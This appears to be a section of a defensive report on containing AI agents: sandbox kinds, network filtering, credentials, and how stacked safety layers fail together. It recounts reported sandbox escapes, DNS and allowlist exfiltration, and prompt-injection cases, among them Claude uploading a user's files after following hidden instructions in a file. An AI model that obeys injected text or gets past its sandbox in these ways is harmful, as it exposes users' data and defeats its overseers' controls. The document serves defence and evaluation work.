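The purchasing assistant's scripts can write to the disk without calling its file-writing tool, so a path check inside that tool does not limit them. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains more generally that an agent's software can inspect a command before starting it but cannot see or control the other programs that the command starts. The operating system can do both, and the limits it sets on a sandbox apply to every program inside.

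### Three strengths of isolation

A program has to go through the kernel to open a file, use the network or start another program. A flaw in the kernel may therefore give a hostile program control of the whole machine. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much they place between the program and the host's kernel.

The lightest kind of sandbox is a set of rules that the operating system applies to a process (a running program). The process deals directly with the host's kernel, which refuses requests that break the rules. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes such a sandbox for Claude Code, built with Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Commands inside it can read files, but they can write only in the project's folder and have no network access by default. Claude Code previously asked users to approve each write, command and connection, and they approved about 93%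 of these requests. The sandbox cut the number of requests by 84%, so users had fewer to approve out of habit.

A container gives a program its own files and its own list of processes, but the program still uses the host's kernel. After a flaw in the Linux kernel became public in 2026, E2B, a sandbox vendor, suggested that customers of container-based services ask whether their provider had patched every host and how long it had been exposed. E2B has a commercial interest here, but any service that shares a kernel between customers should be able to answer these questions.

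Some containers use gVisor, a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program and handles the container's requests before they reach the host's kernel. Anthropic uses it for code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat service. NVIDIA prefers gVisor to a fully shared kernel but says its guarantees may be weaker than a virtual machine's.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor runs it and keeps it apart from the host. To reach the host, hostile code usually has to take control of the virtual machine's kernel and then exploit a flaw in the hypervisor or in the host software that serves it. The cloud company Vercel puts a container inside a small virtual machine, and ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* reports that Vercel counts only the virtual machine as the security boundary.

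| Kind of sandbox | What it confines | What it assumes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on a process | The files, network addresses and system features that a process and its children can use | The rules cover every dangerous feature, and the host's kernel has no exploitable flaw | Somebody has to write complete rules |
| Container | A program to its own files and processes | The host's kernel has no exploitable flaw, and nobody has given the container a sensitive folder or service | One kernel flaw can expose every container on the host |
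| Virtual machine | A program together with its own kernel | The hypervisor and the host software behind it have no exploitable flaw | It starts more slowly, and the host's security software cannot see inside |

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. This troubled some business customers because their monitoring software could not monitor activity inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

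The assumption about host software can also fail. In August 2026, Vercel offered prizes totalling $1 million to researchers who could break its sandbox. Yibelo's *PwnEscape* reports a full escape from a virtual machine to its host. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) quotes Vercel's chief executive attributing the escape to a flaw in KVM, the part of Linux that supports virtual machines. Yibelo's fuller account places the flaw in Linux's networking code, so the host could be at risk even if the hypervisor worked correctly.

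Anthropic advises developers to prefer established isolation software over building their own, because the hypervisors and gVisor it used had been dependable, while a network filter it built itself had failed. The advice is reasonable because attackers have tested established software for longer, but Yibelo's finding shows that such software still needs patching.

### Restricting the network

A script that cannot leave its virtual machine can still send everything it can read to a stranger's server. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, writes that isolation without control of outbound traffic "contains the process, not its consequences". Tuttle works for Vercel and explains how its filter handles a connection:

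1. The host redirects outbound connections and name lookups through a firewall outside the virtual machine, where code in the sandbox cannot switch it off.
2. The firewall reads the name of the requested server, which an encrypted connection normally reveals at the start.
3. It compares the name with a list of permitted domains, and the numerical address with permitted and forbidden ranges.
4. If both pass, it forwards the traffic without decrypting it. For selected destinations, the operator can have the firewall decrypt requests and also check their contents.

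The firewall can usually check where a connection is going but not what it carries. Even the destination is uncertain, because one server may host many websites. Vercel warns in its documentation that a domain rule limits the name a connection negotiates, but not which of those sites receives the request.

A sandbox with "no network" may still permit lookups through DNS, the system that translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Each lookup sends a name out of the sandbox, and a program can hide data in that name. Hadad (2026), in *Cracks in the Bedrock*, demonstrated this kind of leak in the isolated mode of AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents. The security company BeyondTrust had reported the same weakness. According to VPNCentral's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration*, Amazon changed the documentation to mention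 name lookups instead of permanently fixing the code, and recommended a different mode to customers who need stricter isolation. Vercel's strictest setting blocks name lookups as well.

An allowlist can also fail at a permitted server. In *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, Smalley (October 2026) reported that the security company AIR had got data past Vercel's filter through an approved server, which contacted an unapproved one while handling a digital certificate. Vercel had told AIR that it needed time to find a fix.

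Outbound limits are still worth having. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that where these limits were in place, its red team could not connect directly to the agent's machine. The team had to work through the agent, which was slower and less reliable.

### Secrets and data inside the sandbox

Even if the kernel, the hypervisor and the network filter all work as intended, a script can still read whatever the company has placed in the sandbox with it, and companies often place more there than they realise. NVIDIA's red team found access tokens in code repositories, command histories, settings files and environment variables (values a program receives when it starts).

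Blocking the network did not always keep those tokens safe. NVIDIA's testers persuaded several agents to reveal credentials in the chat window by leading them through a series of ordinary-looking tasks that failed. The testers could read the replies because many of the agents answered anyone on the internal network. The stranger who writes to the purchasing company cannot see the assistant's replies, so that attacker could not get credentials this way.

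The company can avoid the problem by keeping credentials outside the sandbox. In Vercel's design, the firewall adds an API key (a secret that identifies an account to an online service) to a request after it leaves the virtual machine, and only if the request is going to the right service. Hostile code can still misuse the service while the sandbox runs, but it cannot copy the key and use it later from elsewhere. The operator can reduce this misuse by attaching the key only to requests for certain operations, such as submitting a result.

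The software that adds the key must then send it only to the right destination. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) describes a failure in Docker Sandboxes, a tool for isolating coding agents. When a developer approved an add-on, the software recorded which domains could receive the developer's keys. It did not check the destinations again on later runs, so a malicious update to the add-on could redirect a key to an attacker's server. The logs did not show that the request had carried a key. The flaw affected keys for 13 services, and Docker fixed it on 30 November 2026 in version 0.55.0.

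### Permitted destinations and local services

Anthropic learned from an outside report that an attacker can steal files through a permitted destination. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, so its network filter allowed traffic to them. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The filter let the upload through because it went to an approved address.

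Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because the entry permits every operation that the destination offers. Anthropic added a second filter inside the virtual machine to accept only requests carrying that machine's own session token. It could not make this check on its servers, where a request from Cowork looks like one from any other customer. The purchasing company would have the same problem with a file-sharing site that both it and its suppliers use.

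In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt with an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, defences that check for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outbound traffic would have stopped the theft.

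A sandbox may also allow access to other programs on the same machine. Developers often let a local service accept any request from its own machine, assuming that only the machine's owner can send one. Microsoft found this assumption in a development version of AutoGen Studio, its experimental tool for building agents, where a local service could start programs without requiring a login. If an agent was browsing the web from the same machine, a hostile page could reach the service through the agent's browser. Before the flaw reached a published package, the maintainers put the service behind the normal login check and stopped letting connection requests specify which program to run.

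### A helper on the wrong side of the boundary

Most sandboxes need some way to move files in and out. Semantic Kernel, the Microsoft framework whose search filter let attackers run code, can execute Python in a cloud sandbox with its own files. Functions on the host transfer files between the host and the sandbox.

In the framework's .NET version, a developer had mistakenly marked the download function as a tool the model could call. Microsoft explains that the model could then set where on the host the function saved a file, and no code checked the location. An attacker could therefore use an injected instruction to place their own file on the host, even though the sandbox was working correctly. In both the .NET and Python versions, the upload function accepted any path on the host, so an injected instruction could make it copy private files into the sandbox.

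Version 1.71.0 of the .NET package fixes the flaw in the download function (CVE-2026-25592). Microsoft removed the marking, so the model can no longer call the function. For developers who call it from their own code, Microsoft added a path check that canonicalises the destination and compares it with a list of permitted folders. It added similar optional protections for uploads.

According to Microsoft, removing the model's access to the function was enough to stop the attack. The path check covers a different case, where a developer's own code passes the function a location that the model suggested. The path check alone would have been a weaker fix, because a model with access to the function could still have overwritten files in any permitted folder.

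### Files that a program outside the sandbox later trusts

A sandboxed agent that shares a folder with the host can affect the host without a transfer tool. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, Pillar Security, July 2026) describes seven findings in four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent wrote a file it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran or relied on that file.

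| Failure mode | Class of flaw | Products | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklists of system features | The rules permitted everything not listed, and the list was incomplete | Antigravity | Google lowered the severity |
| Project settings that act as code | A helper outside the sandbox ran programs or settings that the agent had written | Cursor (three findings), Antigravity (one) | Cursor fixed all three; Google lowered the severity |
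| Commands approved by name | The software treated a Git command as read-only without considering its arguments | Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.95.0 and paid a bounty |
| Privileged local services | The agent could contact Docker's control service, which has more access than the agent | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Fixed |

Project settings account for four of the seven findings. Code editors read a project's files to determine how to build, test and run it, and some start programs named in those files without asking the user. That was tolerable while people wrote and reviewed the files, but a sandboxed agent that can write them can make such an editor run programs outside the sandbox.

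Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of a related problem in Claude Code. In three cases, the program acted on input from a project's folder before asking whether the user trusted that folder. A hostile repository could therefore run commands as soon as a developer opened it. Anthropic fixed this by not reading the project's settings until the user had trusted the folder.

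The Codex finding is a variant of the blocklist problem from earlier sections, although it involved an allowlist. Git has many options that change what a command does, and some write files or start other programs, so a list of safe command names permits far more than its author intended. NVIDIA thinks operating-system rules should make such lists redundant, because those rules would limit a harmful side effect in the same way as any other action.

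Google classed both Antigravity reports as valid security vulnerabilities but lowered their severity because an attacker would first have to deceive a developer or get them to trust a repository containing hidden instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports, citing Neowin, that Google did not patch either vulnerability. It also reports Pillar's reply that trusting a poisoned repository is exactly the everyday risk these agents introduce.

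Google's reason concerns how often an attack would succeed, which Pillar does not estimate. But a sandbox is meant for cases where an agent has already read hostile text. For a developer deciding whether to rely on Antigravity's sandbox in those cases, the two findings matter as much as the five that other products' makers fixed.

### The dispute over Claude Cowork

Another disagreement was about where an attacker starts. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) describes a report by the security company Armadin on the Windows version of Cowork. The host service that controls the virtual machine passed on two settings from its caller without checking them. These settings let the caller run commands with full administrator rights inside the virtual machine and switch off its network restrictions.

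Armadin reported this in March 2026. Anthropic replied four days later that it did not qualify as a security issue, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host.

Anthropic is right under the purchasing company's threat model. A stranger whose only access is through a document cannot use this weakness, because the attack begins on the host and ends inside the virtual machine. Calling it a full sandbox escape is misleading, since the attacker only gets from a restricted session into the rest of the virtual machine.

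It is still a flaw in the service, which relied on its callers to respect limits that it was supposed to enforce. An attacker who already controls an office computer could use it to run programs where the company's security software cannot monitor them, with no limits on the network. Whether that deserves a fix depends on whether Anthropic wants the virtual machine to resist a compromised host. A customer that does not need Cowork can avoid the risk by uninstalling Claude Desktop, as Armadin recommends.

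A later report fits the company's threat model much better. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* describes how researchers at Accomplish AI started inside the virtual machine on a Mac, where injected code would run. They used a flaw in the Linux kernel to gain full control of the virtual machine, and could then read files across the Mac, including cloud credentials. Anthropic had written that two of Cowork's six isolation mechanisms would survive an attacker gaining that control. Those two mechanisms evidently did not protect the Mac's files in the version Accomplish AI tested.

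TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* calls Anthropic's response a partial mitigation. Cowork now runs code in the cloud by default, but people who still run it locally have to tighten the settings themselves.

### Where NVIDIA and Pillar agree

In its article on the PandasAI flaw, NVIDIA called isolation the only reliable boundary for generated code. Cohen and colleagues at Pillar write that "sandboxing your agent is not enough". The two claims are compatible because NVIDIA was comparing isolation with attempts to recognise dangerous code by reading it, while Pillar was looking at what happens to an agent's files after the isolation has worked.

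NVIDIA's guidance on sandboxing goes well beyond the agent's own process. It treats three controls as mandatory:

- The sandbox blocks connections to arbitrary network addresses.
- The agent cannot write outside its project folder.
- The agent cannot change configuration files anywhere, including inside the project folder, and the user cannot approve an exception through the agent's software.

It also recommends putting the whole code editor in the sandbox, along with every helper it starts. In the cases Pillar found involving project settings, a helper might then still run a program that the agent had altered, but the program would have no more access than the agent already had. Pillar recommends the same approach "where possible", along with deny-by-default rules and restricted access to privileged local services. The two companies agree on most of the practical advice once the boundary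 surrounds everything that uses the agent's output.

Few products draw the boundary that widely. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's command sandbox does not cover built-in tools, MCP servers or hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments). To contain all of these, a user has to run the whole program in a sandbox or container. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, praised Anthropic's account of its sandboxes because vendors rarely document theirs thoroughly enough to judge how far to trust them.

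Cowork's agent loop originally ran inside the virtual machine, so a fault during start-up made the whole product unusable. Anthropic moved the loop to the host and left only code execution inside. It considers the added security risk minimal, because the virtual machine still confines the code. Anthropic also moved out local MCP servers, some of which have to work with other programs on the user's computer. NVIDIA's recommendation, however, would put those servers inside a sandbox.

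The wider boundary also has limits, because most work eventually leaves the sandbox. Colleagues download the code an agent has written, and NVIDIA notes that a poisoned settings file in a shared repository can affect everyone who copies it. A company can't put all of its colleagues' machines in one sandbox, so Pillar also wants a record of which files an agent wrote and which programs later used them. Pillar sells a product that keeps such records, but they are useful because a company that knows which settings files came from an agent can have somebody review them before they leave the sandbox.

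NVIDIA's guidance explicitly excludes inaccurate or manipulated output, which it treats as the user's responsibility. Under this guidance, the purchasing assistant's user is responsible for catching any false price in the summary.

### A disposable virtual machine with nothing to steal

The best counterexample to all these warnings is a design that leaves an attacker almost nothing to use. The company creates a new virtual machine for each task, copies in only the files the task needs, and supplies no credentials or network access. The result appears on the employee's screen, and the company then deletes the machine. The script has no permitted destination or local service to contact, and no program on the host reads the files it writes.

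This design defeats nearly every attack in this section if three conditions hold. "No network" has to rule out name lookups too. The screen has to show the result as plain text, because a viewer that loads images from web addresses would make connections from outside the sandbox. Anyone looking at the screen must also be entitled to see everything that went in, or the display itself leaks data, as it did in NVIDIA's chat tests.

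The agent also needs a connection to the model, which for most companies runs on a provider's servers. The company can keep the agent loop outside the virtual machine and send in only the scripts. The loop must then have no other tools that could do harm, because an injection blocked from doing harm through a script could use those tools instead.

The remaining risk is an escape like Yibelo's. Deleting the machine afterwards does not help if a script has already reached the host. A company that handles especially hostile files can reduce the damage by using a separate physical computer that holds nothing else of value.

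This design suits tasks that have all their inputs at the start and produce an answer that a person only needs to look at. Examples are adding up a column of prices, drawing a chart, or running an unfamiliar program to see what it does. For one-off experiments, Microsoft recommends Windows Sandbox, which discards everything when the user closes it. Some tasks that need extra software also fit. Tuttle suggests letting a sandbox install packages during a trusted set-up stage, then removing its access before any generated code runs. The purchasing assistant would therefore finish installing packages before the first offer arrives.

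A fully isolated sandbox prevents agents from doing much of what people want from them. Tuttle points out that a fully disconnected agent cannot copy a repository, query a database or upload its result. Anthropic makes a similar point about claude.ai, where code runs in a temporary container away from the user's computer. The potential damage is minimal, but Claude has no lasting workspace there and cannot reach the user's own files.

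The company could therefore run its price calculations this way without much loss. It could not produce the monthly summary this way if the assistant has to save it in the project folder, where other employees and next month's run will read it. Even for the calculations, a stranger's text might lead the model to write a script that leaves out one supplier's delivery charge. The script would harm neither the virtual machine nor the host, but the employee would see a plausible total that favours the wrong supplier.

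## How much protection a second layer adds

A sandbox does not stop a script that miscalculates a total, so the purchasing company might add another layer, such as a model that reviews each script before it runs. The benefit depends on whether the reviewer catches attacks that get past the input check. Chu reports a consensus in favour of combining "multiple independent mechanisms", but researchers have only recently begun to measure whether the mechanisms used with language models are independent.

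### The arithmetic of two layers

If two layers have miss rates p₁ and p₂, and a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, their joint miss rate is p₁ × p₂. Two such layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together let through 1%. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, extend the example to ten layers with the same miss rate. One attack in ten billion gets through if the layers fail independently, but one in ten gets through if they all fail on the same attacks, in which case nine of the layers add no protection.

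Real layers usually fall somewhere in between. To express this, write 1 when a layer misses an attack and 0 when it catches it. The covariance of two layers is their joint miss rate minus p₁p₂, and the standard deviation for a layer with miss rate p is √(p(1 − p)). The correlation, ρ, is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Rearranging gives

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

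For two layers that each miss 10%, the square root is 0.09, so the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Correlation | Joint miss rate | Share of one layer's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.20 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.43 | 4.9% | 51% |
| 1 (identical misses) | 10.0% | 0% |

If the two layers' failures have a correlation of 0.43, the second layer still halves the number of successful attacks. But a company that assumed the failures were independent would expect only about a fifth as many successful attacks as actually occur.

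Correlation has the opposite effect on false alarms, because a stack blocks a harmless request if any layer does. With false-alarm rates f₁ and f₂, the stack's rate is f₁ + f₂ minus the share of harmless requests that both layers block. If each layer blocks 5% of harmless requests, the stack blocks 9.75% when the layers are independent, 7.7% when their correlation is 0.43, and 5% when they always agree. A layer that catches different attacks may also block different harmless requests, which would raise the stack's false-alarm rate.

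### Why separately built checks fail together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a voting program accepts the majority answer. The method works best if the versions make their mistakes on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether independently written programs fail independently, using 27 programs written from one specification. Each program went through a million tests, according to Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded software. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption for the problem they had studied. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the work,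 and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had misdescribed the experiment.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. On a million random inputs, a single program failed 387 times on average, while a majority vote among three programs failed 131 times, about a third as often. If the programs had failed independently, two of the three would have been wrong together on fewer than one input in the million.

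Programs can fail together without sharing any code. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out an explanation that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985, which is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose 90% of attacks are easy, and each of two layers misses one in 30 of them. The other 10% are hard, and each layer misses seven in ten. Each layer then misses 10% overall. Even if the layers are independent within each group, their joint miss rate is

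0.9 × (1/30)² + 0.1 × 0.7² = 0.1% + 4.9% = 5.0%

This is five times the 1% that multiplying the overall miss rates would give. Ron and colleagues likewise traced many of the shared failures in their experiment to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

### Rules and model judges

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested five layers that check an agent's proposed action just before it runs, and measured how often they miss the same harmful actions. Yang assumes the agent is already compromised and gives each layer only the details of the action. One layer is a set of 174 text-pattern rules. The other four are language models acting as judges: GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus.

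The test set contains 1,119 actions with labels showing the correct response. For 560 of them it is to block the action, for 379 to allow it, and for 180 to give a warning. Yang calculated miss rates from the 560 that a layer should block. Two pairs with similar miss rates gave very different results:

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint rate if independent | Measured joint rate | Multiplication-equivalent layers |
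|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) | 2.06 |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) | 1.32 |

The correlation between Haiku's and Opus's misses works out at 0.43. For the rules and Opus it is close to zero.

The last column converts a joint miss rate into a number of independent layers. Let g be the geometric mean of the two miss rates, √(p₁p₂). Yang asks how many independent layers, each missing a share g, would produce the measured joint rate:

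n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

For the rules and Opus, g is 11.9%, so n = ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119) = 2.06. For Haiku and Opus, g is 10.5%, so n = ln(0.0518) / ln(0.105) = 1.32. Two independent layers score 2, and two layers with equal miss rates that always fail together score 1. The minimum is slightly higher when the rates differ. The score doesn't measure how good the layers are, since two independent layers that each miss half of all attacks also score 2, even though a quarter of attacks get past both.

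The other pairs followed the same pattern. When Yang counted only outright blocks as catches, any two judges gave as much protection as 1.22 to 1.44 layers, and the rules with any one judge gave as much as 1.86 to 2.09. Using judges from different companies hardly helped. Yang added a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, and pairing it with each of the other four gave 1.26 to 1.34 layers.

A layer's own miss rate was also a poor guide to how much protection it added. Yang took each possible set of three judges from the original four and counted the dangerous actions that all three let through. Across the four sets, adding the rules caught 86 of these, while adding the remaining judge caught 22. Yang then added patterns for cloud services to the rules, which reduced the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. The extended rules still caught the same 86 actions, because the judges had already caught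 everything the new patterns found. A crude blocklist of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of dangerous actions on its own, caught nine that the judges had let through.

### Whether asking a person counts as a catch

Each of Yang's layers could also return "review", which sends the action to a person. GPT-5.5 did this for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, and the other layers each did so for 2 to 17. Yang's experiment had no human reviewers, so it could not show whether these actions would have been blocked. The analysis therefore counts them once as blocked and once as allowed.

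GPT-5.5 looked like by far the best judge when requests for review counted as catches, missing only 1.4% of dangerous actions, but its miss rate was 9.8%, similar to the other judges', when they counted as misses. This choice changed five of Yang's conclusions, and counting requests as catches favoured GPT-5.5 in all five. For example, adding it to the three Claude judges seemed to stop 21 more actions, but eight of those were only requests for review. It also seemed more independent of the Claude judges than they were of each other, but about half of that advantage disappeared when requests for review counted as misses.

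A company should count a review as a catch only if somebody examines the action and can refuse it. Even then some harmful actions will get through, because people approve requests out of habit, as Claude Code's users did. The true miss rate therefore probably lies between Yang's two figures.

### Where Yang's result may not hold

The rules come from software that Yang developed, and two of the three sources of test cases had been used to improve them. The rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions from those two sources. On the third source, which covers cloud accounts, databases and other subjects that the rules were not written for, they missed 52.9% (46 of 87). Even if its misses are independent of the other layer's, a layer with that miss rate lets through about half of the dangerous actions that the other layer misses.

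Yang also used part of another team's test set. The rules missed 77% of the 558 dangerous code snippets, and three Claude judges missed 60% to 73%. For pairs that included the rules, the misses were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence. When cases are hard enough to defeat most layers, even very different layers miss many of the same ones.

The near-perfect score for the rules and Opus is based on seven joint misses, which are compatible with a true joint-miss rate from 0.5% to 2.6%. Yang detected no correlation between the rules and the judges, but the tests for independence failed, and Yang does not claim to have established independence. An older version of Opus answered 50 of the model's 112 batches of cases, but Yang repeated the test with fixed versions and found the same difference between the two kinds of pair.

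The experiment included no attacks adapted to the layers. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, then focus entirely on getting past the judge.

### Seven safeguards against jailbreaks

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did use adaptive attackers, but the attacks were jailbreaks, not prompt injections. Their stack has seven safeguards: two filters on the wording of a prompt, two small classifiers that read the model's internal activity, a guard model trained to recognise harmful text, an added instruction that encourages refusal, and a method that runs slightly altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote. They tested it on 100 harmful requests to Vicuna-7B, a weakly protected open model from 2023, and repeated the tests on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses more readily.

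They distinguish three quantities that people often treat as one. The results below are for Vicuna unless stated otherwise.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether an attacker can get the same harmful request past each of two safeguards, using a different prompt for each. Leaving out the guard model, the average correlation between safeguards was 0.585. Much of this correlation arose because some requests were easier to get an answer to, whatever the safeguard. Even with no safeguards, repeated runs of the same attack had a correlation of 0.62. Adjusting for each request's difficulty reduced the average correlation between safeguards by 71%, to 0.171. On Llama-2 the reduction was only 34%, so the role of difficulty varies with the model.

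The joint miss rate depends on whether two safeguards tend to fail on the same prompts, which Yang measured. One of the wording filters and one of the internal classifiers had a correlation of 1.000 over 800 attack prompts because neither blocked any of them. A high correlation can thus mean that neither safeguard works. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend including the unprotected model in every such comparison, to show whether a safeguard changes anything.

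The researchers attacked six safeguards together, leaving out the guard model because it blocked nearly everything. Based on tests of each safeguard alone, a designer would have predicted that 47.3% of attacks would get past all six, but 57.3% did. The best of the six let through 64.7% on its own, so adding the other five reduced the figure by about seven percentage points. The researchers also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and no pair blocked more attacks than its stronger member did alone.

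The guard model and six other safeguards together let through 2.3% of attacks, compared with 3.0% for the guard alone. Those figures are too close to show that the other six helped. The guard's result also depended heavily on the attack. It let through 3% when the attacker recombined stock sentences, but 19% when another language model rewrote the requests, although that attacker tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts. A calculation of a stack's protection from published miss rates therefore probably combines figures for different attackers.

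### What a stack refuses by mistake

Alotaibi and Ahmed also sent the stack harmless prompts, 100 written as counterparts to the harmful ones and 400 sampled from OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusals.

| What refused the prompt | 100 matched prompts | 400 OR-Bench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna with no safeguards | 8% | 16% |
| Guard model alone | 26% | 35% |
| Added refusal instruction alone | 39% | 86% |
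| At least one safeguard, each run separately | 60% | 90% |
| Whole stack | 83% | 99.5% |

The whole stack refused 23 of the 100 matched prompts that no safeguard refused on its own. Some safeguards change the instructions or the prompt, so the others receive different input than they did in the separate tests. The formula for combined false alarms cannot predict these refusals because it assumes each layer behaves the same in the stack as it does alone.

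Ordinary requests would probably be refused less often, since both sets contain prompts that are easy to mistake for harmful ones. Still, a company would gain little by accepting these refusals, because the main attack succeeded about as often against five of the seven safeguards as against the unprotected model.

Layers in an agent can also interfere with each other. *DefenseComposer* (2026) describes how one defence may rewrite a user's request or a tool's result into a format that a later check rejects. In its tests, the attack succeeded or the agent made a call that changed something in 39.0% of runs with a stack of four defences, compared with 31.0% with a combination of two. Adding defences therefore does not always lower this measure of risk. This doesn't prove that the larger stack was less safe, because some of those calls may have been legitimate.

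### Four layers in a multi-agent system

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, report a better result. They built a system of six agents that analyses financial documents, including an orchestrator that assigns work to the others. Paul and Nandy presented the work at a workshop of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Four layers reduced the overall success rate of injections from 31.2% to 4.2%:

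- Each message between agents carries a cryptographic signature and a record of its origin.
- A check at each agent's boundary tests the format and length of messages and looks for instructions.
- Each agent can use only the tools its role requires.
- A monitor looks for unusual patterns of communication.

Each of the four layers was tested alone, and then all four were tested together. The last column of the table shows the combined reduction expected if the layers were independent, calculated by multiplying the reductions each layer achieved alone.

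| Where the injection enters | No layers | Signatures | Boundary check | Limited tools | Monitor | All four | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 19% | 19% | 8.4% | 19% | 14% | 3.8% | 6.2% |
| Tool results | 43% | 43% | 9.5% | 34% | 38% | 4.6% | 6.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 2.8% | 31% | 31% | 24% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| The orchestrator's coordination | 28% | 18% | 22% | 16% | 4.5% | 3.4% | 1.3% |

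The stack did better than predicted for independent layers in three rows and worse in the fourth, so these layers do not show the strong overlap that Yang found between judges. Each layer also works mainly against one kind of attack. Signatures, for example, do nothing against text that arrives in a genuine tool result, such as the purchasing company's offers. For attacks by that route, the boundary check alone cut the success rate to 9.5%, and adding the other three layers roughly halved it.

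The overall figure of 4.2% does not match the table, where weighting the four combined rates by the number of attack types in each row gives 3.2%. The difference is small, but 4.2% is best read as approximate. The attacks were a fixed set of 50 texts for each of 14 types, and the models date from 2024. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that adaptive attackers may do better.

### What makes layers differ in kind

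Two layers are more likely to miss different attacks if they examine different things and decide in different ways. Ghanem lists six things AI systems can share: training data, model ancestry, training procedure, surrounding software, method of checking, and the standard they check against. Changing the vendor mainly changes the training procedure, because vendors train on much of the same public text. That would help explain why Yang's DeepSeek judge added so little independence.

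Layers can also share a blind spot even when they come from different vendors. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give the example of Telugu written in Latin letters. If neither the input filter nor the output filter can read it, an attack written that way passes both.

A different kind of check can protect more than extra layers of the same kind. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a filter on the model's output, used alone, stopped every leak in 15,000 attacks. A stack of defences that relied on the model's own behaviour still allowed some leaks, but the worst scored only 0.10 for severity, compared with at least 0.9 when each of those defences was used alone. The filter's task was easier because it only had to recognise information that should not leave the system. It could not have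 checked whether a price in a summary was correct.

Dung and Mai apply similar reasoning to alignment, which means making AI systems behave as their developers intend. They compare seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the easiest to adopt are training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one. According to their table, all three may fail under the same five conditions, such as when a model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often choose a less reliable technique over a more reliable one if its weaknesses differ from those of the other techniques. They describe their analysis as exploratory, and it gives no correlations because it covers only whether a technique could fail, not how often. But Yang's comparison of the rules with a fourth judge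 supports the same advice.

### Input checks, path checks and sandboxes together

No study appears to have measured how an input check, a path check and a sandbox fail together. Yang's stack contains neither a path check nor a sandbox. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) evaluates several combinations of defences for agents, but assumes that its detector catches 60% of attacks instead of measuring the rate. Darapaneni and colleagues also calculate the effect of stacked layers from assumed catch rates. The analysis of the purchasing company below is therefore based on reasoning about how the layers work.

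The input check examines wording, the path check examines locations, and the sandbox examines the behaviour of a running program. An unusual phrasing that gets past the input classifier therefore does not make a forbidden path look permitted. There is little reason to expect the layers to be as strongly correlated as the two model judges Yang studied.

But multiplying the three miss rates would still be wrong, because no attack in the original design has to pass all three layers. A harmful write through the file-writing tool skips the sandbox, and a harmful script skips the path check.

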